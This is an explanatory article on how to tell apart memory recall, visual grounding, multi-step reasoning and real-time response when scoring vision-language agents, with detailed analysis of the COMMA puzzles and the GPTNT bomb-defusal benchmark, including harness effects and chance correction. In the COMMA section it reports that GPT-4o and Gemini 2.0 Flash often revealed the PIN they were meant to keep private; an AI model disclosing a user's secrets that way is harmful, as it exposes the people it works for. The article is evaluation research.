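# Evaluating multimodal language models on memory recall, visual grounding, multi-step reasoning and real-time response

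## The four capabilities and the ways of scoring them apart

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. A vision-language agent is such a model connected to software that sends it a new image every turn and carries out the actions it writes. These agents operate websites, steer robots through houses and play video games. Developers measure them with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each one, and usually report a success rate, the share of tasks the agent finishes. From a success rate of 30%, a developer cannot tell whether the agent forgot something, misread the image, planned badly or acted too late, and each of those faults needs a different repair.

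### The loop and its four demands

*A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with the older query-and-response use of these models, where one fixed input yields one output. An agent works in a loop. *VAGEN* (2025) and *Beyond Prediction* (2026), two papers on training such agents, describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The environment has a true state that the agent never fully observes. At each turn, the agent receives an observation, typically a screenshot or camera image with some text. The model picks an action based on this observation and all earlier observations and actions. The action moves the environment to a new state, which produces the next observation.

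In this formalism the state changes only when an action arrives, so it leaves out the time the model spends computing, which a test of speed has to add.

An invented task illustrates what the loop can require. A robot in a simulated kitchen is told to boil water in the kettle with the chipped handle and to turn the burner off before the water boils over. On its way in, the robot passes a note in the hallway that reads "Only the back-left burner works." There are two kettles on the counter. The sink is full of dishes, so the robot must clear the sink, then fill the kettle, then light the burner. Once the water boils, the robot has four seconds to turn the burner off.

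Memory recall means using information from an earlier turn that is no longer visible in the current observation; the robot needs it for the note. Visual grounding means matching the words of an instruction to the right object, place or state in the image. Here, the robot must pick the chipped kettle and recognise boiling water. Multi-step reasoning means choosing a sequence of actions in which later steps depend on earlier ones, here involving the sink, then the kettle, then the burner. Real-time response means acting well while the environment keeps changing as the model computes. A test with a paused clock removes this last demand because the kitchen stops while the model computes. The demand remains under a wall clock, where the kitchen runs in real time, and under a token clock, where the kitchen advances by a fixed amount for each token (word fragment) the model generates.

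*COMMA* (Ossowski, Maqbool and colleagues, 2024) names three of the four, all but real-time response, as capabilities that its puzzles test. Other papers divide the capabilities differently. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests navigation agents, separates planning a route from deciding on the next move. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates working out a plan from carrying it out, and a robot can clearly fail to carry out a perfect plan. The division into four is a convenience, and "multi-step reasoning" is an especially broad category.

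### One score, many profiles

Suppose the kettle task needs all four capabilities, that each one works on a given attempt with a fixed probability, and that the four are independent of one another. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the robot succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.30. Plenty of other robots get the same score:

| Agent | Memory recall | Grounding | Multi-step reasoning | Real-time response | Task score | Task score if real-time response were perfect |
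|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Making the model faster would solve the whole problem for agent D but almost none of it for agent B. A developer cannot tell in advance from the benchmark score which of the two they are testing.

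Success probabilities also multiply across steps. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.95 finishes a 20-step task with probability 0.95²⁰, about 0.36, so it can score low on long tasks while performing quite well on every part of them. Sinha and colleagues use the same relationship to calculate the task length at which the success rate falls to a level s. If step accuracy is p, that length is ln(s)/ln(p). The success rate falls to 50% after about 14 steps at p = 0.95 and about 69 steps at p = 0.99. Raising step accuracy by four percentage points therefore makes the manageable task about five times as long, though the gain would hardly be noticeable on a benchmark of short questions.

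Independence is a simplification, though, and the calculated score depends heavily on it. Without it, the four probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 allow any task score from 0 to 0.6. The score is 0.6 if the other three capabilities fail only on attempts where the weakest one also fails. It is 0 if every attempt contains exactly one failure, which is possible because the four failure rates add up to 1.

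We have good reason to expect the capabilities to depend on one another. A robot that misreads the hallway note will later recall the wrong burner even if its memory is perfect, and its plan will go wrong. Chen and colleagues describe this cascade in navigation, where an agent that fails to match a landmark to its instruction stores a false memory, plans from it and turns the wrong way.

Steps also depend on each other. Sinha and colleagues gave text models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced a chosen share of the totals in the history with wrong ones. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though the scoring ignored whether the previous total was right. Models that reason at length before answering did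 not show this effect. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law" and describes outcomes that tend to be either fine or catastrophic.

That null model is still useful because a tester can check it. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes doing so with a "horizon residual", which is the natural logarithm of the success rate predicted from separate tests of the steps, divided by the rate agents achieve on the full task. If the separate tests predict 0.36 and the agents achieve 0.18, the residual is ln 2, or about 0.69. A positive value means that the full task is harder than the separate tests suggest, but it doesn't show why.

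### Construct validity and task impurity

A test called a memory test may not measure memory. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the capability it is named after, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language-model benchmarks. Twenty-nine expert reviewers coded 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. In 61.2% of cases, the capability measured was a composite of several abilities. Only 53.4% of papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

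These percentages are somewhat rough, since agreement was moderate on a sample of 46 papers that the team reviewed twice (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that need audio or video, so it applies only indirectly to agents in moving environments. It recommends measuring each component of an ability separately and testing side requirements, such as a strict answer format, on their own, and this advice fits those agents well enough.

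Measuring the capabilities separately runs into an older problem that psychologists call task impurity: a test of one ability also draws on others. *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Miyake, Friedman and colleagues, 2000) discusses this problem in tests of executive functions, the mental processes that control other mental processes, such as switching between tasks or suppressing a habitual response. An executive function can only be observed while it operates on something else, such as language or vision, so a low score on one test need not mean that the executive function is weak. *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology* (Snyder, Miyake and Hankin, 2015) gives the example of verbal fluency tests, in which a person names as many animals as possible in a minute. The score depends on switching between kinds of animal, on remembering which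 ones have already come up, and on how many animals the person knows.

The kettle task has the same problem, even when simplified. A tester might cut everything except the note and ask the robot, ten turns later, which burner works. To pass, the robot must still have read the note correctly, understood the question and answered in a form the scoring program accepts.

### Chance and the harness

Luck can also raise a model's score. The chance level of a test is the score an agent gets by choosing valid actions at random; Ossowski and colleagues compute theirs by drawing uniformly from the valid actions at each step. If one of a stove's four burners works, a robot with no memory picks it a quarter of the time. If a model picks the right burner in 40% of attempts, and if it guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know, then it remembered the note in only (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 20%, of attempts.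 Retries raise the chance level, since a robot that tries three different burners at random finds the working one 75% of the time.

The other is the harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, history, tools and action format. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines it as the part that determines what the model sees, how its actions take effect and when the episode ends. Under this definition, an agent is a model combined with a harness, and a benchmark scores the two together.

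The harness can have a large effect on the score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with one harness and 55.4% with another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner demonstration in *Where It Breaks*, for which they built an agent that plays Pac-Man from screenshots. They kept the model's weights fixed and changed two rules in the harness. The new harness checked more carefully whether a route left an escape from the ghosts, and it followed a chosen route to the end unless danger interrupted, instead of recalculating after every move. In games with three extra lives, the agent completed 40 of 64 (62.5%) before the changes and 62 of 64 (96.9%) after. They tested only one map, and the harness planned routes using the game's internal data, so the results are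 weak evidence about Pac-Man in general. But someone who saw only the two scores could easily conclude that they came from different models and that the second was the better planner.

A tester also cannot measure the harness effect once and subtract it, because *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) finds that the direction of the effect changes with the model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different harnesses rank the same models. Low values mean that changing the harness can reorder the models. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark of web tasks to 0.85 on another benchmark, with wide uncertainty at the low end.

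The problem is acute for memory recall. If the harness drops old turns to save space, including the one with the hallway note, the robot will appear forgetful even if the model could have used the note.

### Five methods of separation

Testers have five main ways of getting from a mixed score to a particular capability.

The simplest method is labelling, in which the designer marks each task with the capabilities it needs and compares scores between groups of tasks. Labels can also show how much of each capability a task demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of a system with ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 facing a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system is predicted to fail because its second ability is below the level the task demands. However, a given model's weak point may not be the capability that a task's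 label emphasises. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, examined the errors of four models on MathVista, a benchmark that emphasises mathematical reasoning about images. For all four, better visual information would have corrected more of the errors than better reasoning.

Ablation removes one input or component and measures how the score changes. If the kettle robot does equally well after the tester deletes its history, the task did not need memory recall, even if it was labeled a memory task. A sharp drop in the score shows that the history mattered, but possibly for something other than recall, such as keeping track of which dishes the robot had already moved.

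An oracle input works in the opposite direction. The tester supplies correct information so that the agent no longer needs one capability, for instance by repeating the burner note at every turn, and takes the gain in score as a measure of how much that capability's failures had lowered it. Sinha and colleagues did this by giving their models both the dictionary and the sequence of words, which left nothing to plan and no outside knowledge to retrieve. Planning failures therefore cannot explain why Qwen3-32B, the best of the models they tested without step-by-step reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first step but fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns.

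Yang and colleagues used a stronger model as a near-oracle for both perception and reasoning. To strengthen perception, they had the stronger model describe the image without seeing the question, and the weaker model answered using that description. To strengthen reasoning, the stronger model answered from the weaker model's own description. Some errors could be fixed by either kind of help, so the two shares overlap and do not divide the failures into a perceptual part and a reasoning part. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, attribute each failed navigation task to exactly one capability. When they repaired failed runs with the outputs their checks expected, between 81% and 97% of the failures went away. This is strong evidence that the checks catch errors that matter, but weaker evidence that each failure had only one cause.

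A tester can also vary one demand gradually and track the score. The robot might have to remember the note for two turns, then ten, then fifty. A score that falls steadily as the delay grows is stronger evidence of a memory recall problem than a single low score, although a longer delay also gives the model more history to read. In the planted-error experiment with the running totals, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even when the history was completely correct, and errors in the history lowered it further.

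Finally, statistical inference looks for patterns across many tasks and many test-takers. If several otherwise different tests share only one demand, the variation their scores have in common is a purer measure of that demand than any one test. Miyake and colleagues did this with 137 students and nine tasks, three for each of three executive functions. Correlations between individual tasks were low, at most 0.34. The three functions were related, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.63 between their underlying factors, but distinct, since a single-factor model fitted the data significantly worse than a three-factor one.

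Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues (2018), in *The unity and diversity of executive functions*, reviewed later studies of the same type and found that they supported inconsistent models, from one factor to several. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake* argues that such tests share something much more basic than executive control.

The factors are even harder to separate in AI models than in students. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of single-turn questions. Model rankings on "reasoning" benchmarks matched those on "knowledge" benchmarks about as closely as they matched each other. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. The researchers did not first control for the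 general ability that raises a strong model's scores on nearly every test, so it could be hiding real differences between reasoning and knowledge.

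## COMMA: puzzles labelled by the capability they need

Labelling takes the least compute of the five methods because it needs no extra runs. Ossowski and colleagues used it in COMMA, a set of ten puzzles that two models solve together by exchanging text. The puzzles come from *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, a video game in which one player sees a bomb and the other holds the manual for defusing it. The researchers changed most of the manuals so that models could not rely on having read the originals.

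### Two players and ten puzzles

One model, the solver, sees a picture of the puzzle and can act on it. The other, the expert, has the manual but no picture. In the Wire puzzle, the solver sees three to six coloured wires and must cut the right one. The manual contains an ordered list of rules. For example, if there are four wires, more than one is red, and the serial number ends in an odd digit, the right wire is the last red one. The solver has to describe the wires and the serial number, and the expert has to find the rule that applies. In most of the experiments, the solver and the expert are two copies of the same model.

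Each puzzle has 100 fixed starting states, which makes 1,000 games for most models. A game ends when the solver finishes the puzzle, makes a third mistake or uses up its ten turns. Both players can read the whole conversation. The harness carries out an action only if the solver writes the action's name exactly, so an answer that picks the right wire but words it differently has no effect.

Every puzzle carries one or two labels:

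| Puzzle | Labels | What the solver must do |
|---|---|---|
| Wire | Grounding | Cut the one correct wire |
| Who | Grounding | Read out a display and a button label, then press the right button |
| Keypad | Grounding, multi-step reasoning | Press four symbols in the manual's order |
| Maze | Grounding, multi-step reasoning | Steer a mouse to the sphere of the right colour, then press a button |
| Password | Grounding, multi-step reasoning | Cycle through letters until they spell a word on the manual's list |
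| Color | Memory recall, multi-step reasoning | Turn a 4×4 grid white, one group of squares at a time |
| LED | Memory recall, multi-step reasoning | Press a correct letter at each of two to five stages |
| Memory | Memory recall, multi-step reasoning | Press five buttons under rules that refer to earlier presses |
| ATM | Private information | Withdraw or deposit money without revealing the PIN or the balance |
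| Telehealth | Private information | Find the right treatment for a skin lesion without revealing private details |

The success rate is the share of games the solver finishes. Multi-step puzzles also have a partial success score that measures how far the solver got, from 0 to 100. For single-step puzzles, the two scores are the same.

Handling private information is not one of the four capabilities, but it clearly shows that a puzzle's score can fail to measure what its label names. An ATM game counts as a success if the solver completes the right transaction, even if it told the expert its PIN, so the researchers had to measure disclosure separately. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest success rates on this puzzle and also revealed the PIN most often.

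### Scores before and after correcting for chance

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 41.7% partial success and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 33.4%. Four small open models scored between 17.3% and 22.2%, close to the 18.7% scored by a program that picked valid actions at random. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, scored highest at 54.0%, but its overall figures are doubtful because the paper gives its overall success rate as 50.9%, while its success rates on the ten puzzles average 39.8%. Even the lower figure is above GPT-4o's success rate of 32.5%.

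Averaging GPT-4o's scores by label gives a first capability profile. The gap is GPT-4o's score minus the random one, in percentage points:

| Labels | GPT-4o, partial success | Random, partial success | Gap | GPT-4o, full success | Random, full success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding only (Wire, Who) | 85.0 | 50.5 | 34.5 | 85.0 | 50.5 | 34.5 |
| Grounding and multi-step (Keypad, Maze, Password) | 20.7 | 6.0 | 14.7 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
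| Memory and multi-step (Color, LED, Memory) | 24.3 | 17.7 | 6.7 | 11.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |

GPT-4o had slightly higher raw partial success on the memory puzzles than on the multi-step grounding puzzles. But it beat the random score by 6.7 points on the memory puzzles and by 14.7 points on the multi-step grounding puzzles.

The random scores are high because the solver gets three tries. A solver that cuts one of n wires at random, and may pick the same wire again, succeeds within three tries with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)³. That is 70% for three wires and 42% for six. If all four wire counts are equally common, the average is 55%, close to the random program's 57%. The Who puzzle has six buttons, so the formula gives 42%, and the program scored 44%. A caption on Ossowski and colleagues' project page states that the puzzles cannot be solved without the expert, which is untrue of these two. *Automated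 Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rates a pass rate of 10% or more from guessing as at least a moderate problem. Wire, Who and LED all exceed that threshold, with random play finishing 14% of LED games.

Subtracting chance from the score slightly understates performance on puzzles with a high chance level, since they leave less room for improvement. The formula used earlier for the stove burners, (score − chance)/(1 − chance), corrects for this. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies it to every question before averaging, and Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes a similar rescaling for a public ranking of language models. Applying the formula to each COMMA puzzle and then averaging by group gives GPT-4o 73% on the grounding-only puzzles, 15% on the multi-step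 grounding puzzles and 8% on the memory puzzles.

The formula assumes that a model without the answer guesses as the random program does, but some models do worse than that. A solver that makes the same wrong press three times has effectively had only one guess, and a single guess on Who has a one in six (17%) chance of being right. R1-OneVision, a small reasoning model, scored 17% on Who. That may be a coincidence, but a model this far below the random program is clearly not making a fresh guess each time.

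The reversal in GPT-4o's profile is also fairly uncertain. The raw difference between the two multi-step groups is 3.7 points, about one and a half times its standard error (the typical size of the error from having only 100 starting states). The corrected difference is 8 points, nearly three times its standard error, so different starting states would probably not undo it. Different puzzles might undo it, because each group has only three and their corrected scores vary widely, from 2% to 33% in one group and from 0% to 19% in the other.

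The reversal also disappears when only finished games count. The memory puzzles then stay ahead after the correction, with 6.7 points to 3.0, although that difference is within the noise. GPT-4o got a third of the way through the mazes on average and finished 4% of them, so its grounding score depends heavily on whether a partly finished maze earns credit.

### Why the labels cannot isolate memory

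Even with scores free of noise and luck, a tester could not use the labels to work out how much harder a puzzle becomes when it needs memory. This is because every puzzle outside the two privacy puzzles has exactly one of the two labels, grounding or memory.

A simple model makes the problem visible. Let a puzzle's expected score be a + gG + mM + sS, where G, M and S equal 1 if the puzzle has the grounding, memory or multi-step label and 0 if it does not. The constant a is the score on a puzzle that needs none of the three, and g, m and s are the changes each label brings. With the partial-success gaps from the table, the three groups give:

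- a + g = 34.5
- a + g + s = 14.7
- a + m + s = 6.7

Subtracting the first line from the second gives s = −19.8, and subtracting the second from the third gives m − g = −8.0. The equations do not determine g and m separately. Grounding might have no effect while memory lowers the score by 8 points, or grounding might lower it by 30 points and memory by 38. Both solutions fit exactly, because raising g and m by the same amount and lowering a to match leaves every prediction unchanged. The privacy puzzles do not settle this because they add another unknown effect.

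The model also assumes that the effects of labels add up, which is doubtful if a puzzle requires all of its capabilities at once. Designers of educational tests study that case in cognitive diagnosis, where a table called a Q-matrix lists the skills each question needs. According to *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2013), a test can tell all skill profiles apart only if every skill has at least one question that needs only that skill. COMMA has two such puzzles for grounding and none for memory recall or multi-step reasoning. A solver that has an excellent memory but cannot plan would pass Wire and Who and fail the six multi-step puzzles, and so would a solver with neither ability.

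Adding more puzzles of the same kinds would not fix this. *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (2017) recommends that at least three questions require each skill. COMMA already meets that condition, with five puzzles for grounding, three for memory and six for multi-step reasoning, but it lacks puzzles that require only one skill. *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models* (2026) gives examples of established tests that differ widely in this respect. The grammar section of an English proficiency exam has at least three single-skill questions for each of its three skills, while only 3 of the 20 questions in a well-known test of subtracting fractions require a single skill.

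Mixed questions remain useful if other questions have established which skills a model has. *SkillEval* (2026) estimated language models' skill profiles from 9,523 questions, then examined a puzzle about people trading books, which required tracking both events and objects. Models with both skills solved it 74% of the time, compared with 22–33% for models with only one.

### Removing the conversation history

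An ablation can test for memory without relying on the labels. Ossowski and colleagues reran GPT-4o with both players able to see only the latest message instead of the whole conversation. Overall partial success fell from 41.74% to 36.20%, and they concluded that memory is crucial. (The ten puzzle scores without history average 37.0%, so the true drop may be a little smaller.) The individual puzzles give a different impression:

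| Puzzle | Memory label | Full history | Latest message only | Change | Standard error of change | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | No | 33 | 3 | −30 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Telehealth | No | 64 | 56 | −8 | 6.7 | 16 |
| Memory | Yes | 31 | 24 | −7 | 5.0 | 15 |
| Wire | No | 98 | 95 | −3 | 2.6 | 57 |
| Keypad | No | 27 | 24 | −3 | 3.4 | 18 |
| Color | Yes | 10 | 8 | −2 | 2.1 | 6 |
| ATM | No | 47 | 45 | −2 | 7.4 | 0 |
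| Who | No | 72 | 71 | −1 | 6.4 | 44 |
| LED | Yes | 32 | 37 | +5 | 5.2 | 32 |
| Password | No | 2 | 7 | +5 | 3.0 | 0 |

Only Maze changed by more than twice its standard error, and Maze has no memory label. The average drop across the other nine puzzles is 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.7. The average drop is 1.3 points for the three puzzles with the memory label and 9.3 points for the three multi-step grounding puzzles. The standard errors treat the two settings as separate samples. Comparing results from the same starting states could make the standard errors smaller but would not change the averages.

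The manuals explain much of this pattern. In Maze, the colour of a ring in the middle determines which sphere is the goal, and only the expert knows the rule. Once the expert has named the sphere, the solver needs memory recall to keep track of it while steering, because the name is not in the picture. The solver could ask again, but that would use up one of its ten turns, which were already scarce. Even with the full history, GPT-4o made only about 17 mistakes in 100 maze games and finished four. A third mistake ends a game, so at most five games can have ended that way, and at least 91 ran out of turns.

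Another possible explanation is that the COMMA solver keeps repeating one move in the maze even though it can still identify the target sphere. In *VisGym* (2026), a collection of interactive visual tasks, models without any history tended to repeat the same action. The researchers suspect that a model has a default move, such as going left, and keeps making it when it cannot see what it has already tried. Repeating the name of the goal at every turn, while still hiding the rest of the conversation, would distinguish this explanation from forgetting the goal.

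LED has the opposite problem, because nothing in it depends on earlier presses. At each stage, a coloured light sets a multiplier. Letters are numbered from A = 0, and a letter is correct if its number times the multiplier, starting again from 0 after 25, gives the number of the letter diagonally opposite. If the light is red, the multiplier is 2, so D (3) is correct if G (6) is opposite. The picture shows the light and the letters, and the manual lists the multipliers. Remembering the multipliers would save the solver a question, but the same is true of the expert's rules in any puzzle. GPT-4o also scored no better than random play on LED with its full history, so the ablation had no above-chance performance to reduce.

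Color does need memory, because its rules refer to the group the solver pressed last, and those squares have since turned white. But GPT-4o scored 10% on this puzzle, against 6% for random play, so its score had little room to fall.

The Memory puzzle needs recall too, though a solver can get a lot of partial credit without it. The manual has four rules for each of the five stages, and 11 of the 20 refer to an earlier press: none in stage 1, two each in stages 2 and 3, three in stage 4 and all four in stage 5. If all the rules are equally likely to come up and partial success is the share of stages passed, a solver that applies every rule correctly but stops at the first one that refers to an earlier press would score about 36% on average. GPT-4o scored 31% with its full history. Full success is a better measure of memory on this puzzle because the last stage always depends on an earlier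 press. GPT-4o achieved it in 22% of games with history, and random play never did.

The labels overlap and are incomplete. Ossowski and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles also test memory implicitly whenever a solver has to avoid repeating a mistake. The Color, LED and Memory puzzles also require grounding, since the expert's instructions refer to things in the picture. The labels also show only whether a puzzle needs a capability, whereas some later game benchmarks rate how much of it is needed.

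The researchers' second sign of weak memory is that the models' success rates level off after four or five turns while human solvers keep improving, which suggests that the models learn little from the conversation. The limit of three mistakes could produce the same plateau, because a game ends when it reaches the limit and extra turns can no longer help. GPT-4o averaged 2.74 mistakes per game on Keypad and 2.79 on Color, so at least 74% of Keypad games and 79% of Color games must have reached the limit.

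Other benchmarks have found much larger effects from removing history. In *HumanCLAW* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models can act through a body, removing the text history cut navigation success from 27.0% to 11.0% and object interaction success from 18.9% to zero. Removing the harness's verifier instead cut navigation success to 2.0%, so memory is not the only component whose removal causes a collapse. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) reports that phone-operating agents become "essentially unusable" without short-term memory. For one of those agents, however, the ablation removed both the earlier turns and the agent's written reasoning, so either loss could be responsible.

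Testers learn more from varying the length of the history than from deleting it. *ProSoftArena* (2026) gave GPT-5 the last 0, 1, 3 or 5 steps of its work in professional software. Longer histories helped a lot in R, a programming language for statistics, where the agent builds on its recent edits. They helped only a little in the design program SolidWorks, where the screen changes so fast that old coordinates become useless. In *HumanCLAW* a short history gave nearly all the benefit, and in *VisGym* performance dropped when models received the full history. An agent can evidently have too much history as well as too little, but COMMA tested only the two extremes.

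### Error types, human players and time

Ossowski and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 read the conversations and sort the failures into four kinds of error. In a roleplay error, one player acts as if it were the other. Misinterpretation means misreading the puzzle, and miscommunication means ignoring what the other player said. In a repetition loop, the solver repeats a wrong action in a situation it has already met. Miscommunication and misinterpretation were the most common errors for both o4-mini and the open model LLaMA 3.2. Often the solver tried to work out the puzzle by itself.

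These error categories do not match the capability labels. Misinterpretation is close to a grounding failure, but there is no category for bad planning. A repetition loop looks like forgetting, but a solver that misreads the same picture the same way every time will also repeat its mistake. The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. The researchers adjusted its instructions until it correctly classified 94% of a calibration set of only 50 conversations, ten for each error and ten normal ones. Testing the judge on the conversations used to tune it probably overstates its accuracy. The judge also comes from the same company as two of the three models it judged, which the researchers note could bias it.

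Two of the four categories are about communication, which every COMMA puzzle requires but none of the capability labels cover. Giving one model both the picture and the manual would remove the need to communicate. Later benchmarks such as *Sanzaru* (2026) and *PARLEY* (2026) make communication the main subject. In one *PARLEY* task, both agents see the same grid, but one can place only X and the other only O, so they have to coordinate without describing a picture.

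For the human baseline, the researchers themselves played the solver in 100 games, ten per puzzle, with GPT-4o as the expert. They scored 69.0% overall and describe this as an idealised upper bound, but o4-mini beat them on the LED puzzle, 64% to 30%. They didn't finish any of the Color games, even though they had designed the puzzle, and GPT-4o's advice may be part of the reason. On the Memory puzzle they failed five of ten games while making five mistakes in total. At most one of those failures can have come from a third mistake, so at least four came from running out of turns, which can happen to a person who hasn't forgotten anything.

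Human baselines are often limited or missing in other benchmarks too. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on vision-language benchmarks and found that 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those 49 stated a time limit.

Time plays almost no part in COMMA. The Password puzzle shows a countdown, and the sample settings that Ossowski and colleagues published with their code include a total time, but the paper's experiments limit only turns and mistakes. The closest measure to speed is an efficiency score, the harmonic mean of partial success and 1/(1 + τ/1000), where τ is the average number of tokens per puzzle. GPT-4o scored 0.52 and o4-mini 0.15. These scores imply that GPT-4o used about 450 tokens per puzzle and o4-mini about 10,000. Because the experiments had no time limit, o4-mini could use about twenty times as many tokens and still come first. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues,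 2026) went back to the original video game, where the bomb's clock keeps running while the models write.

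## GPTNT: all four demands at once, then removed in turn

In *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, the player who sees the bomb is the Defuser and the player with the manual is the Expert. COMMA reduced this game to flat puzzles that pause until the player acts. Parekh and colleagues built GPTNT on the commercial game itself, where models need memory recall, grounding, multi-step reasoning and real-time response at once. They then removed demands in stages to find out where the models failed.

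### One bomb, four demands

The bomb is a box with six faces. The front and back hold a countdown timer and up to eleven puzzle modules. The four narrow sides carry a serial number, batteries, ports and indicator lights, and the rules for some modules refer to these. The Defuser sees one face at a time and has to rotate the bomb to see another. To defuse the bomb, the players must solve every module, in any order. Each mistake adds a strike and makes the timer run faster. A game fails if the players get a third strike, which sets off the bomb, or run out of time.

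The Simon Says module needs all four capabilities. One of its four coloured buttons flashes, and the Defuser must press a button in response. According to the game's official *Bomb Defusal Manual*, the right colour depends on the flash, on whether the serial number contains a vowel and on how many strikes the players have. If the serial number has a vowel and there are no strikes, the answer to a red flash is blue. If the module next flashes red, then green, the answer is blue, then yellow. The sequence grows by one flash per stage until it has five. After a first strike, the answer to red, then green becomes yellow, then blue.

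The players need multi-step reasoning because they have to find the serial number before pressing anything and then press up to five buttons in order. Using the serial number takes memory recall because it disappears from view when the Defuser turns back to the module. Keeping track of the rest of the sequence also takes recall, since the Defuser can press only one button per turn. The Defuser needs visual grounding to see which buttons flashed and to press the ones the Expert names. The timer runs the whole time, so the players lose if they are too slow, even if they make no mistakes.

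Memory recall in GPTNT is mostly recall of text, because the harness discards older images. The Defuser receives the current image and the one before it on most modules, and sixteen frames covering four seconds on the two modules with flashing lights. Once the serial number is no longer in these images, a model can recall it only if one of the players wrote it down.

### No defused bombs in real time

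GPTNT normally runs on a wall clock, a setup Parekh and colleagues call asynchronous play. The two models run in separate loops, and the game continues while they generate output. If the Defuser takes ten seconds to produce an action, the timer drops by ten seconds, and the action is applied to the bomb's state at that point. The Expert may send several messages in the meantime, which the Defuser receives together on its next turn.

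Five models played ten bombs each under these conditions, with copies of the same model in both roles. They were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and two open models, Qwen3.5 27B and InternVL 3.5 38B. The bombs came from levels two and three of the game's seven and had three or four modules and a time limit of 180 or 300 seconds. No model defused a bomb, and together the five solved 15 of 170 modules.

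Ten pairs of people played the same ten bombs. Nine pairs defused at least one, but the average pair defused only 2.8, and nobody defused either of the two hardest. People had some advantages. They talked aloud, played a tutorial first and could discuss earlier bombs between games, and 11 of the 20 had played before. Still, the weakest pair solved 18 modules, more than all five models combined.

Ten attempts per model is a small sample, so Parekh and colleagues also had Qwen3.5 try the easiest bomb 50 times. It failed every time, which suggests its true success rate there is below about 6%. The results are much weaker evidence about the best models, because the researchers deliberately chose mid-sized ones. Larger models tend to reason at length, which uses up game time, and they cost more to run. As of December 2026 there appear to be no published GPTNT results for newer models, so the zero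 success rate may well be out of date.

### Removing the clock and the other modules

The first simplification is a paused clock, or synchronous play. The players take turns, and the game freezes while the models write. The timer advances by three seconds after each Defuser turn, roughly the length of the game's animations, but doesn't advance after Expert turns, so a 300-second bomb allows 100 Defuser turns. Unlike a token clock, this one advances by the same amount for a single click as for a long message.

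The second simplification is a bomb with only one module. There are eleven types of module and ten versions of each, so every model played 110 of these games per setting. In the last two settings, one model plays alone, first with the manual and then without it.

| Setting | Clock | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | InternVL 3.5 | Qwen3.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or four modules, two players | Wall | 15.8 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 9.5 |
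| Three or four modules, two players | Paused | 30.0 | 22.5 | 15.8 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 18.3 |
| One module, two players | Wall | 12.7 | 8.2 | 14.5 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| One module, two players | Paused | 39.1 | 38.2 | 20.9 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 24.4 |
| One module, one player with manual | Paused | 40.0 | 34.5 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 24.5 | 25.1 |
| One module, one player without manual | Paused | 26.4 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 11.8 | 16.9 |

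All figures are percentages of modules solved. On the full bombs, pausing the clock raised complete defusals from zero to two out of 50, one by Sonnet 4.6 and one by GPT-5.2. With a single module and a paused clock, the models still failed three times out of four.

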